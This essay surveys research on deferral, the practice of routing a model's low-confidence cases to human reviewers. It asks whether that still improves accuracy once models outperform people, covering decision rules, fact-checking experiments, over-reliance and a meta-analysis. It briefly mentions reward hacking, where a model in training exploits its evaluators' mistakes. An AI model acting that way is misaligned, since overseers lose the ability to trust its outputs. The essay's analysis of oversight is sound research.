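# Whether uncertainty-based deferral still helps once AI systems exceed human competence

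## What deferral is and when it pays

In machine learning, deferral means handing a case to a person instead of using a model's own answer. For example, a clinic might use a model to sort photographs of skin lesions. The model answers when its confidence is high. Photographs for which its confidence falls below a set threshold are called flagged cases and go to a doctor, who can examine the patient and run more tests. Using confidence scores to choose between model and person for each case is called confidence-based routing. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a similar approach to content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm filters out inappropriate material that is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest.

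Some proposals for overseeing AI systems use the same arrangement to decide questions such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model has lied in a conversation. Human attention is scarce, so it seems sensible to use it where the model is unsure, but this improves the result only if the person does better on the flagged cases than the model would have. That was a safe assumption while models were plainly weaker than people. It becomes an open question once models are more accurate than people, and much of the case for this kind of oversight depends on the answer.

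### Abstaining at a fixed price

The formal treatment of deferral began without a person in the model. Chow (1957) treated character recognition by machine as a problem in statistical inference and assigned separate weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. This work led to Chow's rule, which dates in its usual form from 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and a rejection a loss of *c*. A model that is right with probability *p* has an expected loss of 1 − *p* if it answers and *c* if it abstains, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*.

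For a yes-or-no question with *c* at 0.2, the model answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through this case and notes that the rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold the probability is on. For example, the model answers yes whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

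The penalty *c* is often hard to specify. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) discusses versions of the problem that don't need it, such as answering as many cases as possible while keeping the risk on those cases below a set level. In every version, a stricter threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, and engineers commonly plot one against the other.

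Low confidence can also have different causes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates ambiguity rejection, where the right label is unclear even for familiar kinds of input, from novelty rejection, where the model had little or no relevant training data. Chow's rule does not use this distinction, but it matters when someone has to handle the rejected case. A doctor may also be unable to read a photograph that is too blurred for the model, but may regularly see a type of lesion that was missing from the model's training data.

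### Putting the person into the comparison

In Chow's setting, each rejection carries a fixed penalty *c*, whatever happens to the case afterwards. In a clinic, somebody still has to diagnose the rejected case, and may get it wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this into the training objective and called the result learning to defer. Their objective still counts the model's loss on the cases it answers, but replaces the fixed penalty on each case it passes on with the human decision-maker's actual loss on that case. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for somebody who was never wrong.

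Doctors are more accurate on some illnesses than on others, and Madras and colleagues give an example of why this matters for deferral. A model for detecting melanoma is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so it defers to the doctor whenever it detects signs of one. If the doctor is even less accurate on these cases, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. On illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest. The same reasoning applies to a judge who uses a risk score to decide bail. If the judge is inaccurate or biased about some group of defendants, the model's uncertainty about that group is a poor reason to leave the decision to the judge.

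Mozannar and Sontag state the decision rule exactly. Write *m*(x) for the model's chance of being right on case x, which is the probability of its most likely answer, *h*(x) for the person's chance of being right on the same case, and *a*(x) for the cost of asking, measured in units of one error. Answering costs 1 − *m*(x) on average, and deferring costs 1 − *h*(x) + *a*(x). Hence:

**defer only if *h*(x) − *a*(x) > *m*(x)**

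A threshold on the model's confidence treats the person's accuracy as constant. Chow's threshold of 0.8, for example, would be correct if the person had an 85% chance of being right on every case and consulting them counted as 0.05 of an error. If the person's accuracy varies, the threshold defers some cases the model should keep and keeps some it should defer. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right on each of two cases, and a doctor is 90% likely to be right on one and 40% on the other. The threshold sends both to the doctor, although the model is more likely to be right on the second. It also keeps a case on which the model is 85% likely to be right and the doctor 99%. Improving the model's confidence estimates won't fix this, because the threshold would still ignore how the doctor's accuracy varies.

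Papers account for the burden of consulting a person in different ways. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a weight on the expert's errors and adds a fixed penalty for each consultation. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) limits the share of cases to which people can contribute. Its setting is somewhat wider than deferral, because the person may give information to a second model instead of a verdict, but its theorem also covers deferral. The best policy is to ask where asking reduces the expected loss by more than a threshold, which is determined by the limit. The threshold is never negative, so even a designer with human hours to spare should not use them on cases where the person would make the answer worse.

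Estimating *h*(x) requires a sample of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. One can then train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare its output with the first model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model is then trained without regard to the expert's strengths. In their example, there are two groups of cases, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model can draw only a straight line between the classes. If the model is trained by itself, its line probably won't separate the classes in either group, but if it is trained together with the router, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one properly.

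Even careful studies of deferral can leave out how well the human performs on the deferred cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five that set a threshold on an uncertainty estimate. The task was to detect glaucoma in a dataset of 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The uncertainty methods generally did better. One of the learned methods deferred mostly positive cases, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. The study scored each method by accuracy on the images the model kept, which is a fair measure of whether the method finds the model's likely errors. But the score doesn't include doctors' accuracy on the deferred images, so it can't show whether patients would have received better diagnoses.

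### What deferral gains

The gain from deferral follows from simple bookkeeping. The answers that the model keeps are the same with or without deferral, so any difference must come from the flagged cases. If *q* is the share of cases flagged, and *h* and *m* are now the accuracies of people and model over the flagged cases taken together, then:

**gain over the model alone = *q* × (*h* − *m*)**

This formula doesn't include the general record of either the person or the model. The table gives an invented example of what can happen with a better model. Each column starts from 1,000 cases.

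| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model keeps | 850 | 950 |
| Model right on these | 816 (96%) | 931 (98%) |
| Flagged cases | 150 | 50 |
| Model right on flagged cases | 90 (60%) | 35 (70%) |
| People right on flagged cases | 105 (70%) | 27 (54%) |
| Total right, model alone | 906 | 966 |
| Total right, with deferral | 921 | 958 |

With the earlier model, deferral adds 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.60), or 15 correct answers per thousand cases. This takes 150 consultations, so deferral is worthwhile only if a consultation costs less than a tenth as much as an error. With the better model, deferral adds 0.05 × (0.54 − 0.70), a loss of 8 correct answers per thousand. Human accuracy on the deferred cases falls from 70% to 54% because the better model keeps many of the cases that people found easy, leaving them with harder ones. The example doesn't show how steeply human accuracy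 falls in practice, which would have to be measured. But even if it had stayed at 70%, the 50 consultations per thousand cases would have produced no net gain.

The change cannot be seen by looking only at the model. The better model is less accurate on the cases it flags than on the cases it keeps, as a designer would want. Its accuracy is 98% on the kept cases and 96.6% overall, so its deferral would pass a test of the kind used for the glaucoma images.

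### The most that deferral could gain

The loss of 8 is a net figure. Deferring a flagged case corrects an answer if only the person is right, spoils one if only the model is right, and otherwise makes no difference. The figures for the better model are consistent with anything from no corrections and 8 spoiled answers to 15 corrections and 23 spoiled answers. If the 15 corrections exist, a router that could pick them out would turn the loss into a gain.

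This is the reason for considering an oracle router, an imaginary device that picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases on which the person is right and the model wrong the opportunity, and the share with the reverse outcome the risk. The oracle's accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. It also equals the person's accuracy plus the risk, since both sums count the cases on which at least one of them is right. Subtract the accuracy of whichever source is better, and what remains is the smaller of the two shares:

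**ceiling on the gain over the better single source = min(opportunity, risk)**

Shi and colleagues compared a model with committees of three people on 3,957 items from tasks relevant to AI safety. The model was right on 65.3% of items and the committees on 62.5%. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, while the model was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. An oracle that deferred to the committees on exactly that 12.7% would have gained 12.7 points over the model alone, reaching 78.0%, but the routing methods they tested gained nothing on average.

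In the literature, complementarity means that people and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. This is a stricter standard than beating the model, because a team can beat a weak model by letting a strong person answer everything. Similar overall accuracy does not guarantee complementarity, because combining a person and a model helps little if both fail on the same cases.

The opportunity can never exceed the model's error rate, because people cannot correct an answer that was already right, so its upper limit falls as models improve. In the example above, the earlier model made 94 errors in a thousand and the better model makes 34, so the most that any router could add has fallen from 9.4 points to 3.4. At one error in a thousand, it would be a tenth of a point. The remaining errors can still be important. This calculation counts all errors alike, but an oversight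 scheme may exist to catch one rare and very serious mistake. The general form of the loss in Mozannar and Sontag lets errors carry different weights, and with unequal weights a small opportunity can matter a good deal.

The ceiling also applies only to choosing between two finished answers. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four possible labels, one for each combination of two binary facts. The model sees one fact and the expert sees the other. Each can do no better than guess between two labels, and no rule that chooses between their answers using only what the model sees can be right more than half the time. A router that accepts only answers discards the expert's fact, whereas a system that receives both facts is right every time.

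### Calibration and discrimination

Because the decision rule compares probabilities, it depends heavily on the quality of the confidence scores, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

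A model that is right on 90% of all cases and assigns 90% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use its scores to decide which cases to defer because they don't discriminate between right and wrong answers. If a model instead assigns 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, its scores are very poorly calibrated but discriminate perfectly, so deferring every case below a threshold between the two would catch every error.

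Routing needs discrimination to find the cases worth flagging. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) makes this requirement precise: raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the kept cases if, and only if, no band of confidence contains answers that are more accurate, on average, than those above it. This condition concerns only the kept cases, so a model can satisfy it even if people do worse than the model on every case it flags.

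Comparing a model with a person requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A designer choosing between a model that reports 70% confidence and a person with a 54% chance of being right needs to know that the model is right about 70% of the time when it reports that figure. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the probabilities contain estimation errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

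Perfect discrimination would remove the danger in the 1,000-case example. If the model flagged only its errors, *m* would be zero on the flagged cases, and people could only improve the results. The loss arises because 35 of the better model's 50 flagged answers were right. So deferral does harm when discrimination is imperfect and people are less accurate than the model on the cases it flags.

### Senses of "superhuman"

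Whether deferral still helps once systems exceed human competence depends on what "exceed" means. A model that is superhuman on average is more accurate than people over a whole set of cases but may be worse on some of them. This is a weak condition. The model that Shi and colleagues measured met it by less than three points, and the opportunity for deferral was more than four times as large.

A model is superhuman throughout if it is at least as accurate as people on every identifiable group of cases. Then *h* − *m* is zero or negative for any set of cases that a router could flag, so by the gain formula deferral cannot improve accuracy. There may still be an opportunity, because people may be right on some cases where the model is wrong. An oracle could pick out those cases, but a real router could not, because nothing identifies them in advance. Which groups are identifiable depends on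 the available signals, so a model might be superhuman throughout for a router that uses only the model's stated confidence, but not for a router with a better signal.

Both of these senses concern who gives the right answer more often, not whether people can judge an answer once they have it. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it line by line, and can then serve as a verifier, meaning any test, proof checker, model or person that judges a finished answer without having to produce it. There may also be answers that people cannot judge. Handing over the case then achieves little, and the accuracies in the gain formula become hard to measure, because people can no longer tell which answers were right. Shi and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish how complementarity behaves with superhuman systems. They suggest that as the gap between human and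 AI competence grows, AI assistance may have to generate evidence, tests or verifiable subtasks that let people assess answers beyond their own abilities.

There are roughly three views on what should happen to the flagged cases. Some hold that deferral still helps because people and models make different mistakes, so people can correct some errors even when the model is more accurate on average. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues extend, falls under this view. Others hold that deferral stops helping once people are less accurate than the model on the flagged cases, and that uncertainty must instead trigger further work, such as verification, splitting the problem into parts, or more computation. A third group holds that a system must still ask people about aims, permission and facts that only they have, however accurate it becomes at everything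 else.

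## The view that deferral still helps because people and models make different mistakes

This view concerns models that outperform people on average but not in every case. For deferral to help, people must do better than the model on some cases, and a signal, such as the model's low confidence, must let a router find those cases.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that deferral can still help because the frontier of AI is "jagged". A model may beat people across a domain but unexpectedly fail on certain problems within it, and its own confidence can help to locate those problems. They also think that people and models may be harder to exploit when they evaluate answers together. A model in training can learn to produce whatever its evaluator wrongly rewards (reward hacking), but an answer that exploits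 a weakness of AI raters may not get past a person. They did not test this possibility. They also claim that people have the last word on human values, which does not depend on how often people or models make mistakes.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, add that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. If so, a second model could be a poor substitute for a person even when the model is more accurate.

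There is good evidence that people and models make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues used a coefficient that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. It was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) found some distorted photographs that all six human judges identified with high confidence but at most one of five image classifiers got right, and others with roughly the opposite pattern.

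But 0.41 is still noticeably above zero, and people whose mistakes differ from the model's may also make many more mistakes than it does. So it matters how much extra human error this difference can offset.

### How large a gap a combination can survive

Steyvers and colleagues model each judge, person or machine, as giving every possible label a score and favouring the label with the highest. The right label scores higher on average, but noise can push a wrong one above it. A judge's strength is the right label's average lead, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The noise may be correlated between two judges, so that an image that misleads one tends to mislead the other. The model combines the two sets of scores using Bayes' rule, which gives the weaker judge less weight and accounts for the correlation.

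A pair combined in this way is exactly as accurate as a single judge of some greater strength *r*. Write *P* for the person's strength, *M* for the machine's, ρ for the correlation between them and ρ′ for the correlation between two machines of equal strength. If the noise has the same spread for everyone, then:

**person and machine: *r*² = (*P*² + *M*² − 2ρ*PM*) / (1 − ρ²)**

**two machines: *r*² = 2*M*² / (1 + ρ′)**

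The formula for two people has the same form as the one for two machines. Steyvers and colleagues speak of complementarity only when the mixed pair has a larger *r* than both two people and two machines, whereas the usual standard is to beat the better single source. Their test is sensible for anyone deciding whom to consult, since a second model usually costs less than a person.

A yes-or-no question makes the condition easy to work through, because a judge of strength *r* is then right with probability Φ(*r*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A machine that is right 90% of the time has a strength of 1.81. For their own predictions about images, Steyvers and colleagues set the correlation at 0.33 between person and machine and 0.71 between two machines, close to what they had measured. With those values the formulas give:

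| Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One machine | 90.0% |
| Two machines | 91.7% |
| Machine and a person who is right 85% of the time | 92.5% |
| Machine and a person who is right 75% of the time | 90.5% |

The first person is a better addition than a second machine, but the second person is a worse one. To be as useful as a second machine, a person must be right about 82% of the time, which is eight points below the machine's accuracy. If the person's errors were uncorrelated with the machine's, 70% would be enough, while at a correlation of 0.6 the person would need to reach 88%. This threshold also rises as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99% of the time and the correlations stayed the same, the person would have to be right about 95% of the time.

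In theory, adding a person to one machine almost always helps. The formula for the mixed pair implies that *r*² exceeds *M*² by (*P* − ρ*M*)²/(1 − ρ²), which is never negative and is zero only when the ratio of the person's strength to the machine's equals the correlation. In the example, that happens when the person is right 66% of the time. Below that accuracy, the ideal combination gives the person's score a negative weight and uses it to estimate the noise that both judges share. This explains why, as Steyvers and colleagues note, a higher correlation can help when two judges are very unequal, though oversight schemes seem unlikely to rely on this effect.

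The guarantee requires combining the judgements ideally. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows that an AI's signal cannot worsen the decisions of a person who uses it perfectly, though it helps less the more it overlaps with what the person already knows. Any failure in that framework must therefore come from people misusing the advice. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that decision-makers who are unsure how good the AI's information is can still guarantee themselves an improvement when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own. However, the correlations measured so far between people and models are positive.

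Steyvers and colleagues tested their condition on 1,200 photographs at four levels of distortion. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people and used five image classifiers, each trained to four degrees on the distorted images. This gave them 320 comparisons across a wide range of human and machine accuracy. The mixed pair did best only within a relatively narrow range, where the person and the machine performed at similar levels. The result therefore supports the view for machines somewhat better than people, but not for machines that are far better.

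### Weighting judgements by confidence

Unlike deferral, the combination above needs a human judgement on every case, not only the flagged ones. This lets it use a person's confident disagreement even when the model's confidence is high.

It helps to ask people how confident they are. On the most distorted photographs, Steyvers and colleagues found that human-machine pairs were 73.8% accurate without this information and 74.8% accurate when people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The machine's scores mattered more, since accuracy fell to 70.1% without them.

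Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with a simpler one. Each judge's answer becomes a number whose sign shows the option chosen and whose size shows the judge's confidence. A logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each judge. They tested this on 100 neuroscience questions in which people and language models had to tell the real abstract of a published study from a version with altered results. A model's answer was the version whose text it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

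The three language models were slightly more accurate than the human experts. Even so, every team of models improved when a person joined it, and a model did better with a person than with a second model. When Yáñez and colleagues discarded the confidence ratings, teams with a person were no longer reliably better than teams without one. But discarding confidence did no harm in the photograph task, because the image classifiers gave high scores to almost everything, so their confidence carried little information.

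The neuroscience result comes from a favourable setting. Yáñez and colleagues chose questions and models for which the performance gap between people and AI was small, since people might have nothing to add to a vastly superior teammate. The models were from the Llama 2 family, which newer models far outperform. The experiment confirms that slightly weaker people can help, as the formula already predicted for judges whose errors differ enough.

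### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested deferral itself, on a task closer to AI oversight. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was factually accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had already labelled each sentence, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

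The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro further trained for the task. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, for example, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

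The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters, recruited online and without special training in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. (An appendix gives the majority figure as 84.7%. The AI is ahead on either number.)

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a difference of 10.8 points. By the gain formula from the previous section, deferral should therefore add 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8). That raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which matches the figure Jain and colleagues report.

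The reported figures also show that deferral worked because the flagged sentences were harder for everyone but much harder for the AI. On the 1,638 sentences that the AI kept, the figures imply an accuracy of about 92% for the AI and 82% for people. On the flagged sentences, the AI's accuracy was more than 30 points lower, while the human majority's was only 11 points lower.

Deferral added about 30 correct verdicts, after subtracting those that people changed from right to wrong. At 5.5 ratings per flagged sentence and an average of 25 ratings an hour, this works out to roughly 60 hours of human work, or two hours for each additional correct verdict.

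### Help that informs and help that misleads

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it did badly on. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, another saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate, and the rest saw the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts, confidence, or some combination of these.

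On the 280 flagged sentences, unaided individuals were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw only search results and selected quotations reached 73.3%. No other form of help gave a statistically significant improvement. The reason becomes clear when the sentences are separated by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
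|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Full help was the most useful kind when the AI was right and the most damaging when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The damage is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when one's own unaided answer would have been better.

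Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its overall verdict with its reasoning. They also did so when they saw the verdict with its confidence, even though that confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. Perhaps a verdict is easier to set aside when it comes without an argument or a number.

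Quotations have a different effect because they separate what the AI found from what it concluded. The AI's conclusions about flagged sentences were wrong about 40% of the time, but the web pages it found could still contain the answer. Debate also avoided over-reliance, but raters who saw the debates did no better than unaided raters, even where the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them ignored the debate text, which was twice as long as the text in any other condition.

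To test whether raters relied on the AI to save effort, Jain and colleagues offered some of them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. So people seem to have found the wrong arguments convincing, which is harder to fix than laziness.

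Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 people to measure how the quotations affected a majority vote. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the flagged sentences. By the gain formula, this adds 3.5 points to the AI's accuracy, and they reported a total of 91.3%.

### What changed when the raters improved

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then practised on this task or similar ones. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. The AI rater was unchanged and still more accurate than they were.

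Deferral still worked. With the threshold still at 0.62 and no help for the raters, the combination reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a difference. With them the combination reached 90.5%, and their effect on the flagged sentences was not statistically significant. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on the flagged sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and lowered the combination's accuracy to 88.9%.

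This is probably because practised raters could find for themselves what the quotations had given novices, so the quotations no longer added information, while a wrong verdict could still lead them to abandon a right answer. They remained better than the AI on the flagged sentences in every condition, so deferral still helped even with the most harmful form of help.

This wave also changes how to interpret the 91.3%, which came from an experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues compared it with the 89.3% that raters achieved in the first wave, before they had this practice, so some of the two-point difference must come from practice. When raters with and without quotations worked at the same time, the difference was 0.2 points. The earlier comparison between separate groups is cleaner evidence that quotations help novices, but it was one of nine comparisons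 with the same baseline, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons.

### How far the result carries

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best accuracy on 1,918 sentences, and then reported the result on those same sentences. A threshold chosen this way tends to look better than it is, because it may happen to catch sentences that the AI got wrong by bad luck. The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The later wave had new human ratings but used the same threshold, sentences and AI verdicts, so any luck in the AI's errors would have carried over. Only a test on new sentences could settle this, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they set none aside for choosing the threshold.

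Errors in the labels could also account for some of the gain. People supplied the labels, so if trained and untrained raters made the same mistake, it would count as a case where people were right and the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. But a gain of 30 sentences in 1,918 is small enough for a modest number of shared mistakes to matter, particularly if they were concentrated among the hard sentences that the AI flagged.

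Later studies on wider sets of tasks found much less benefit. Xu and colleagues found that routing gained 0.4 points over the AI, and Shi and colleagues found no gain on average. Fact-checking with web search may suit deferral unusually well, because an ordinary person can look things up and an AI's runs tend to disagree with one another when its searches turn up conflicting pages.

The case for deferral is also stronger than the case for giving people an AI's answer and letting them decide. In the fact-checking experiments, people with AI help never overtook the AI when they rated every sentence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) found the same in medicine. It considers a person who sees the AI's answer before making a final decision and keeps any answer on which the two already agree. It proves that if the AI is more accurate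 on average, the team beats both members only when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. This is the gain formula with overridden cases in place of flagged ones.

They checked the condition against seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The AI was more accurate than the doctors in four of the seven, and in all four, doctors who overrode it were wrong more often than right. On knee scans, for example, doctors kept a right answer against a wrong AI 202 times and a wrong answer against a right AI 238 times. Doctor and AI together did better than either alone only in the three settings where doctors were more accurate on average. The four settings where the AI was more accurate all used a simulated AI, whose errors may not have resembled those of a real system. Still, the results show that people who could correct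 a model do not reliably know when to do so. With deferral, the router makes that decision instead.

Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target". Their raters improved during the study, and AI raters will improve too, which could shrink the gain as in the earlier 1,000-case example. The threshold and the form of help therefore need to be measured again whenever the people or the model change. Each measurement requires cases with trustworthy answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as models approach the level of the experts who supply those answers.

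## The view that deferral stops helping and uncertainty must start further work

Jain and colleagues found that people beat a generally more accurate AI on the sentences it flagged. On the view in this section, that advantage is temporary, because a better model flags fewer cases and people do worse on the ones that remain. The argument has five steps:

1. As a model improves, the cases it still flags are harder.
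2. People are less accurate on harder cases, and eventually they become less accurate on the flagged cases than the model itself.
3. From then on, a person's answer replaces a right answer more often than it corrects a wrong one.
4. A person's signature may also make the result seem more reliable than it is.
5. The model's uncertainty therefore still shows where more effort is needed, but no longer that a person should supply it.

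### What each step depends on

Step 1 follows almost by logic alone if "harder" means harder for the model, since a model with useful confidence scores stops flagging the cases it has mastered. Whether the remaining cases are also harder for people is an empirical question. They would not be if the model improved mostly on cases that are hard for people and kept flagging some that are easy for them. Some of Steyvers and colleagues' distorted photographs, for example, were easy for people but hard for machines.

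Step 2 is empirical, and most of the argument depends on it. Its proponents sometimes make the stronger claim that people's accuracy falls faster than the model's as cases get harder. Two studies provide relevant figures. One is the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. In the other, Xu and colleagues compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, then picked out the items on which the model was least confident (the bottom tenth of most datasets).

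| | People | AI | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: sentences the AI kept | about 82% | about 92% | −10 points |
| Jain and colleagues: flagged sentences | 71.3% | 60.5% | +10.8 points |
| Xu and colleagues: all test items | 49.9% | 68.9% | −19.0 points |
| Xu and colleagues: low-confidence items | 28.4% | 37.7% | −9.3 points |

In both studies, the AI's accuracy fell further than people's on low-confidence items, so the stronger claim looks wrong. But step 2 requires only that people end up less accurate than the AI on those items. In the second study, people started so far behind that they still trailed by 9.3 points after the gap halved. The low-confidence set contained 191 of 1,586 items (12%), so by the gain formula, sending all of it to unaided people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.1 points (12% × 9.3).

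These studies used different tasks, raters and models, so they can't show what happens as a single model improves. A direct test would give the same cases to a series of increasingly capable models and compare people's performance with each model's on the cases that model flagged. Step 2 would be false if people did better than every model on those cases.

Step 3 follows arithmetically from step 2 unless the person's answer does something other than replace the model's, or some errors matter much more than others. Designers still sometimes overlook this step. For example, concept bottleneck models make predictions through intermediate concepts that a person can read and correct, and their designers usually assume that the corrections are right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and uses learning to defer instead.

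A team's success can also hide how little the person is contributing. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts don't prove this, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. But if it is right, the team's advantage came from things people knew and the model didn't, and it would disappear as the model learned them.

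### False assurance

Step 4 is empirical too. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and could check it online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

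AI assistance can have a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues showed people several candidate answers from a model, committees correctly answered 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong, down from 36.7%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Their accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the fall.

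Both studies tested only reviewers, but Step 4 also makes a claim about people who later see that a human reviewer approved the result. That claim would be false if those people knew how often reviewers miss errors and adjusted their trust in the approval to match.

The steps before step 5 show when a person's answer should not replace the model's, but not that anything else would do better. Step 5 therefore also depends on whether checking the answer, splitting the problem up or spending more computation on it would improve the flagged cases. If none of these helped, low confidence would still be a useful warning, but no further work would be worth starting.

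### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people add anything to a more accurate AI. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these gave 370 measurements of the effect of working together.

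They compared different kinds of task using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| People and AI together, compared with | Measurements | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
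| The better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI alone, where AI was better | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where people were better | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but adding people to a better AI usually made the result worse. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A team's performance therefore can't be just an average of its members' performance, since an average can't exceed the better member's.

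In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in detecting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

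The kind of task significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, but showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not. When people had to choose between options or give a number, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better, though the difference was not significantly different from zero (*g* = 0.19). Most oversight decisions involve choosing between options or giving a number.

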